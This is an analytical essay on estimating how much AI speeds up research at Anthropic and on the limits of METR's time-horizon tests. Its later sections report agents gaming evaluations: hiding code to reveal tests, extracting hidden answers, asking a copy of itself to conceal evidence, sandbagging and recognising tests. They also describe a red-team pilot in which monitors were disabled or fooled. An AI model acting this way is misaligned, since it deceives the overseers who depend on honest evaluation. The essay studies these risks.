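Even the value figures may be too high. Respondents recalled that in March 2025 AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable, at a time when METR's trial with other programmers was measuring a slowdown. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could see the resulting work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

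Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold increase in output in March 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent answering it. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, estimated that research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI had sped up by a factor of only about 1.6.

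### Eight times as much code

In July 2026 Kwa started instead from a count that Anthropic had published. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa converted this into an increase in a researcher's total output with the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula for production that needs more than one input:

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

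Here *M* is the increase in code, *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and *U* is the increase in their output if AI helps with nothing else. If researchers spent half their time coding, *U* is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

This answer hardly changes if we change the assumption about how well code can substitute for the rest of research. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will shift time from coding to other work, so they could have merged eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast. If it is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller gain in coding speed would produce the same increase in code. For an eightfold increase, these two effects almost cancel, and most of Kwa's versions put the answer between 2.3 and 3.1.

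The line count is a weaker point. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has grown wordier by a factor of 1.83, the central estimate, researcher output has only about doubled. Some of the extra code may also be barely useful. Kwa considered about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, but some colleagues at METR disagreed with the method and the conclusion.

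By the same formula, a tenfold increase in output would require a hundredfold increase in code. Anthropic was far short of that, though it already had a model too strong for METR's suite to measure reliably. This supports METR's judgement in 2025 that agents near the 20-hour bound would not make researchers ten times faster. It also shows that researchers could still get much more done with such agents, which METR's conclusion about automated research did not rule out.

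### A doubling in the pace of progress

METR then got access to much better data. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it spent 11 weeks working with internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and drew on about 15 interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

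The main public evidence is models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. If the earlier models were underestimated, part of the apparent acceleration is an artifact of their low scores. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single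 jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, but that its internal models do not fit this pattern.

A faster rise in scores does not by itself show that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI had already found an acceleration on several measures that seemed to coincide with the first reasoning models in 2024, and a new training method could explain it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

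Readers cannot check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Some public evidence supports the doubling itself, but METR judged the share due to AI from mostly private data.

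In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

1. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. For example, if methods supplied half of the earlier progress, they must now improve three times as fast.
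2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so methods that improve two to three times as fast require researchers to work four to nine times as fast.
3. The easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that it may now be about tenfold.

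Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12-fold, which is close to Cotra's but has the usual weaknesses of self-reports. The second step is sensitive to its assumption. Kwa cites a rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which labour counts for slightly more than experiments, with an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5. Under this rule, researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast for methods to improve twice as fast, and 7.4 times as fast for methods to improve three times as fast.

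The estimates measure different things, so a reader can't compare them directly:

| What changed | Multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source developers' speed, early 2025 | 0.84 | Randomised trial |
| Returning developers' speed, second trial | 1.2 | Randomised trial, probably too low |
| Value of technical workers' output, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 | Self-reports |
| Merged code per Anthropic contributor, second quarter of 2026 | 8 | Anthropic's count |
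| Anthropic researchers' output, second quarter of 2026 | about 2.5 | Kwa's model |
| Pace of Anthropic's progress since October 2025 | 1.9 | METR's analysis of benchmark scores |
| Researcher speed-up needed for a doubled pace | 4 to 10 | Cotra's model |

In 2025, METR set its threshold at a tenfold speed-up of researchers. If Cotra's highest estimate is right, Anthropic reached that threshold within a year of METR's argument. This would mean that a company can reach it while people still run its research. It would not refute METR's forecast, which covered OpenAI's models up to May 2026.

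### Engineering and judgement

METR's estimate of a doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and the gain on other research may be smaller. Lorica points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI similarly warned that the acceleration it found may be smaller on tasks whose results are harder to check.

Anthropic described a similar divide in its own work in April 2026, in a passage that Kwa quotes. It said that AI was mainly speeding up engineering, not research judgement, and that the total effect was well short of a doubling. Kwa considers this consistent with a much larger gain for individual researchers, because research also depends on computing power. Under Greenblatt's rule, researchers who get 2.83 times as much done raise the pace of research only 1.77-fold.

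An agent with poor judgement would probably fail to run a research project alone, but people could still hand it most of the engineering.

### Acceleration before full automation

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because it could not do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

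In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found this evidence inadequate. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50 percent. Sixteen such answers would be consistent with a 40 percent risk, which is far from very low. Five employees first gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them privately to clarify. METR found that one of the five never answered the question directly, but that Anthropic's summary counted this person as a no.

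METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own test results and partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research.

The other main fault METR found, which a better survey would not have fixed, is that ruling out full automation of research does not rule out a dramatic acceleration. METR gave the example of AI systems that could make research much faster by doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results, while people still decide the overall direction.

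Suppose a researcher spends 10 days of a 100-day project choosing the question and interpreting the results, and the other 90 on everything else. If agents did those 90 days of work ten times faster, the project would take 19 days, a more than fivefold speed-up. The same agents might fail every time if they had to do the whole project alone, because they chose bad questions. They would then score zero on a test made of such projects, and an evaluator who took that score as proof that they were incapable would miss the speed-up.

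The researcher can also divide the 90 days into pieces that would take a person a few hours each, check each piece and give the agents the next one. The agents then need a horizon of only a few hours, even though the project takes months. A short time horizon therefore doesn't rule out automated research, because the horizon limits how much an agent can do before someone has to step in, and a developer has plenty of people who can.

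METR's 2025 argument avoids part of this mistake, because its threshold was a tenfold speed-up rather than full automation, and it gave a reason why supervision would keep the speed-up below that level. But tenfold is a very high threshold. Under Greenblatt's rule, making researchers 3.5 times as fast doubles the pace of research even with no extra computing power, and making them ten times as fast raises it about 3.5-fold. METR could therefore have been right that its threshold was out of reach even while AI was doubling the pace of research. Whether that is dangerous depends on how well the developer can oversee research at the new pace, which tests of the agents won't measure.

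### The model and the company

Since July 2026, Anthropic's threshold has been based on the company's rate of progress. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic must observe or expect its models to improve at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much, and AI doing research must plausibly be the cause.

Anthropic's public risk report of August described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic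 risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intended as an early warning.

On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share offering to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's safety tests, that the model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the system card covers only Mythos 5.2, while the prospectus contains a forecast for Anthropic's research as a whole.

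A time horizon is evidence about only one model. A company's pace of research also depends on its unreleased models, how many copies it runs, how much computing power it has for experiments and how well its staff use the agents, so the pace can rise while the best model's horizon stays the same. For example, if an agent succeeds at 80 percent of one-hour tasks and a researcher does the rest by hand, learning to supervise each task in 5 minutes instead of 20 raises the researcher's speed-up from 1.9 times to 3.5 times with no change to the agent.

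## What happens when agents outgrow the tests or cheat on them?

Evaluators lose the evidence for an inability argument when an agent passes nearly every task, or when it cheats so often that they can't tell what it could have done without cheating. METR's suite had both problems in the first half of 2026.

### Too few hard tasks

If an agent fails only a few tasks, the estimate of its horizon depends on those few. If it fails none, the results put no upper limit on the estimate. As agents saturate the tests, the upper bound therefore becomes unreliable before the lower one. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 95 percent interval extended from the estimate by a factor of about 2.2 in each direction, whereas Claude Opus 4.6's extended by a factor of 2.3 downwards and 5.5 upwards, to 66 hours. The upper bound matters most for an inability argument, because the evaluator has to show that the model is no more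 capable than some limit.

METR had tried to keep its task suite ahead of the models. At the end of January, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Five weeks later, Cotra wrote that the suite was nearly saturated and that capability levels in the range of the best models were very hard to tell apart.

A rough calculation shows why 31 tasks are too few. Suppose they take people 12 hours each and the curve has the same slope as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's. A model with a 16-hour horizon would pass about 17 of them, and a model with a 32-hour horizon about 21. Doubling the horizon adds only about four passes, while luck would typically move the count by about three. A few faulty tasks, or a few wrong estimates of how long the tasks take people, could hide the difference completely.

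In May, METR reported only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, which is equally consistent with 17 hours and 170 hours. The bound in METR's 2025 argument was 20 hours, so METR could no longer use the suite to tell whether a model was above or below it.

The critical essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argued that the problem was easy to fix because METR could afford to build longer tasks. A METR staff member replied that METR was working on it, but that long tasks are hard to make for reasons other than money. METR had already helped build a collection of very long tasks, but models partly saturated it during development.

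### Estimating the ceiling

In November 2025, METR checked for saturation using a hypothetical agent that matched the best tested agent on each task. This agent had a time horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven tasks that looked faulty.

These figures estimate how high the suite can measure. An agent scoring below the composite can improve by solving tasks that another agent has already solved, so evaluators know those tasks are possible. To score above the composite, an agent has to solve tasks that no agent has solved, and some of those may be impossible because they are ambiguous or need a tool the agent lacks. Lucky runs and perhaps undetected cheating raise the composite's score, so the true limit for an ordinary agent could be lower.

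METR reasonably concluded that the suite was not saturated for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was far below both figures. But the 20-hour bound was above both figures, and METR's worst-case projection for April 2026, 13 hours 25 minutes, was above the lower one. If OpenAI had beaten the forecast, METR might not have been able to show it with the suite it used to make the forecast.

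Faulty tasks also matter more as agents improve. Removing the seven suspect tasks raised the time horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about 28 percent each, and that of the composite by 56 percent. Seven faulty tasks account for a tenth of the failures if an agent fails 70 tasks, but half if it fails 14. METR looked for faults only among failed runs, which makes the corrected figures too high, because tasks that are faulty in the agent's favor would stay in the suite.

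### Three horizons for one model

Cheating made little difference to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's result. METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 runs. The monitor flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed cheating in 14, about 4 percent of all runs. METR scored those 14 as failures. The monitor had caught 95 percent of an earlier collection of known cheats.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold, a basic loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways:

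| How METR counts cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, original suite | GPT-5.6 Sol, suite 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 2 h 42 min | 11.3 h (5 to 40 h) |
| Leaves those runs out | Not reported | 71 h (13 to 11,400 h) |
| As success | About 3 h 50 min | Over 270 h |

The choice changes the older model's horizon by a factor of 1.4 and the newer one's by at least 24. The top of GPT-5.6 Sol's middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. That interval is wide partly because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

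To see where the three results come from, suppose an agent succeeds honestly in a fraction *s* of its runs at some task length and cheats in a fraction *c*. Scoring the cheating as failure gives a success rate of *s*, and scoring it as success gives *s* + *c*. The rate the agent would have achieved if it had never cheated must be somewhere between them:

$$s \;\le\; P(\text{success without cheating}) \;\le\; s + c$$

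Leaving out the cheating attempts gives a success rate of *s*/(1 − *c*), where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed honestly and *c* is the share that cheat. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheats. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheats count as failures, 50 percent if they are left out and 70 percent if they count as successes. On GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's slope, going from 30 to 70 percent corresponds to about three doublings of the horizon, or an eightfold difference.

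The middle figure leaves out the runs where the agent cheated, so it is right only if the agent would have done as well in those runs without cheating as it did in the others. Agents probably cheat more when they are stuck, in which case leaving out those runs makes the agent look more capable than it is. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it.

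Counting cheating as failure can understate an agent's capabilities, which is more dangerous for an inability argument than overstating them. The agent may have been able to do the task honestly but found a quicker way. The cheating can also demonstrate a relevant skill. Getting hidden source code out of a test environment is a small version of what an agent would have to do to steal its own weights, and that theft would count as a success even though it broke the rules. Under METR's standard method, a model that exploits every weakness it finds can get a shorter horizon than an equally capable model that follows the rules.

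Counting cheating as success doesn't measure this skill well either. METR's human times are for doing the task as instructed. If a task takes a person 20 hours but the exploit takes half an hour to find, a successful cheat is evidence of half an hour's work in computer security, but it enters the curve as 20 hours of engineering. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure of over 270 hours therefore mostly shows that the suite's long tasks had exploitable weaknesses, and doesn't mean that the model can do seven weeks of work.

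Evaluators could repair the weaknesses and rerun the tasks to get honest attempts to score. They would also have to fix the wording of the scaffold's prompts and the task instructions, because METR thinks both affect how often a model cheats. A change in instructions could therefore change a model's horizon without changing its abilities.

### Practice, published answers and test awareness

A program can grade METR's tasks, and developers train models on tasks of the same kind. METR expected the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of open-source repairs, to be quite similar to those on which OpenAI had directly trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Such training can raise a model's time horizon more than it raises its other abilities. Overestimating ability in this way is a safe error when the aim is to show that a model is weak. The training also makes it harder for a model to hide its ability, since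 it has rewarded the model for doing its best at this kind of work. METR cited the SWE-bench score as one reason to think that the model had not underperformed.

Published solutions usually cause errors in the same safe direction, by making a model look more capable than it is, but their effect is hard to separate from real skill. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped when METR left out the public tasks, and either could explain the drop. A model may also have seen a task discussed in its training data even if its developer never deliberately trained it on that task.

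Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is the dangerous case because it makes a capable model look weak. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could recognise a METR task fairly easily. Of the 81 reasoning transcripts METR checked for sandbagging, 31 came from RE-Bench, including 11 from an early version of the model, and 50 came from artificial scenarios about misbehavior. None came from HCAST, which supplies most of the longer tasks behind the time horizon. The monitor flagged seven runs, all of which human reviewers judged to be false alarms. METR said it hoped to check the reasoning in all its main tests in future.

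METR also argued that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was too unreliable to deceive evaluators well, since its 80 percent horizon was unlikely to exceed two hours. METR projected that limit from earlier models, which avoided the circularity of relying on the model's own score, since a deceptive model could have lowered it. However, the argument weakens with each generation and fails for a model whose capabilities jump suddenly, which is when evaluators would most need it.

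Reading a model's reasoning has limits too. In 2025 METR had AI models review GPT-5's reasoning. It concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely and found many cases of cheating. That method works if the model writes down what it is doing. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic found that this model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. A reviewer could read all of such a model's reasoning and miss that it knew it was being tested, though a model that knows this won't necessarily fail on purpose.

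METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior in fairly obvious ways. OpenAI noticed and shared the incidents, so METR expected it to notice something worse as well. METR also wrote that it might worry more about a future model that behaved much better, because training could have taught that model to avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR judged that an evaluator can't resolve this worry with pre-release tests and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

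### Tasks that take weeks

When METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol proved unreliable, METR used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend instead. These measure the same kind of software ability, so they could replace the horizon but did not cover what it leaves out.

Longer tasks would at least make measurement possible again. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, tests whether an agent can rebuild a working program from scratch. The agent can run the original but can't see its source code or use the web. Its version must produce exactly the same output, including on tests the agent hasn't seen. The 25 programs range from small command-line utilities to interpreters and cryptography tools.

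Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week. That range spans about three doublings, and its low end is four times METR's 20-hour bound. Opus 4.7 scored 56 percent on the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

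In November 2025, METR's first example of a 20-hour task that agents would probably fail was rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. MirrorCode's tasks are much the same, but without the graphics. These results rule out one argument for inability, that agents lose track of any project longer than a few days.

MirrorCode results are much weaker evidence that agents can do other work of the same length. The agent can run the original program as often as it needs to see what the new one should do, and it can find nearly all of its mistakes by comparing outputs. The requirements don't change, and mistakes can be undone. MirrorCode therefore lacks most of the messiness features that Kwa and colleagues used to rate METR's tasks. The METR employee who replied to the critical essay also considered MirrorCode less representative than the existing suite.

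Adding such tasks to a time-horizon suite could produce a horizon of weeks while leaving the agent's judgement untested. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing, alongside any horizon, a plot of how hard tasks are for AI against how long they take people, especially when a benchmark adds longer tasks. This plot would reveal part of the problem, for example if three-week rebuilding tasks were no harder for agents than ten-hour research problems. But the plot depends on the human times, and METR already uses an expert's estimate instead of usable timings for 29 percent of its tasks. Timings for the longest rebuilding tasks would be hard to get, because almost nobody will pay several engineers to spend 17 weeks rebuilding a program that already exists.

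Memorization is a particular concern here because all the programs are open source, so models have probably seen the originals in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorization. Models rebuilt several that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorization can't fully explain the results, though it may have inflated them.

Very long tasks are also expensive and slow to run. The main leaderboard has 15 programs, each in two programming languages, and Epoch AI runs each of the 30 tasks three times. Those 90 runs would cost about $23,000 if each cost as much as gotree. The Decoder reports that a single run on one of the largest tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days.

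### Work that people have to judge

METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for only ten business days before its release in September 2026, less time than that one run took. METR (2026) tested it on five tasks. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments that people had rated. METR asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

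The second question is about the company, so testing the model alone could not answer it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) stated that the company's internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, and said external testing was consistent with its conclusions. METR's tests were not meant to check whether Anthropic had met any of its thresholds. Six weeks later, with far more internal data, METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had probably about doubled.

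The revised suite that Kinniment and colleagues presented in November does more to test judgement. Newsroom America, relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the results. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing useful evaluations is part of AI research, and the researchers who scored the designs would have been the ones to use them, so this task tests some of what automatic scoring leaves out.

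It also shows why judgement is harder to track than programming. If every model scores zero, evaluators can't tell whether the best one is close to success or far from it, just as they can't compare models that pass everything. Researchers could give partial credit, but they would have to agree on what counts as half a useful evaluation. Better tests of research judgement would still reveal little about how well models can hide from investigators.

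The eight open-ended challenges in METR's spring assessment cover more of the threats. For example, an agent trying to hack METR's own infrastructure faces a real organization's defenses instead of a flaw planted for an exercise. But eight results are far too few to fit a curve or set a threshold. They show how agents fail, such as through poor strategy or clumsy concealment, better than they measure how quickly agents are improving.

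Companies' records of their own agents' work could show how much the clean tests overstate agents' abilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons projected from benchmark scores. At 80 percent success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections. The ratios are uncertain because the projected horizons were extrapolated rather than measured. The internal data also come from ordinary work at AI companies, so the ratios are much better evidence about automated research than about escape.

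### Assessing the company

METR now proposes to assess companies as well as models. Under its proposal in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, investigators would study a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training might be suppressing signs of something worse. They would also analyse whether the developer's agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research. METR thinks periodic assessments of this kind are much more promising than assessing each model at release.

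The pilot covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used agents. One METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving AI model to test the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors can read a model's reasoning, and they would have caught the researcher's plan almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

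This exercise avoids saturation because a skilled person can play the part of an agent more capable than any that exists. It also addresses the validity problem by testing the defenses an agent would face. But the conclusion applies only to that company's defenses at that time. It also depends on monitors being able to read the model's reasoning, and it would not cover a stolen copy running without monitors. Whether such a copy could survive still depends on the model's own abilities.
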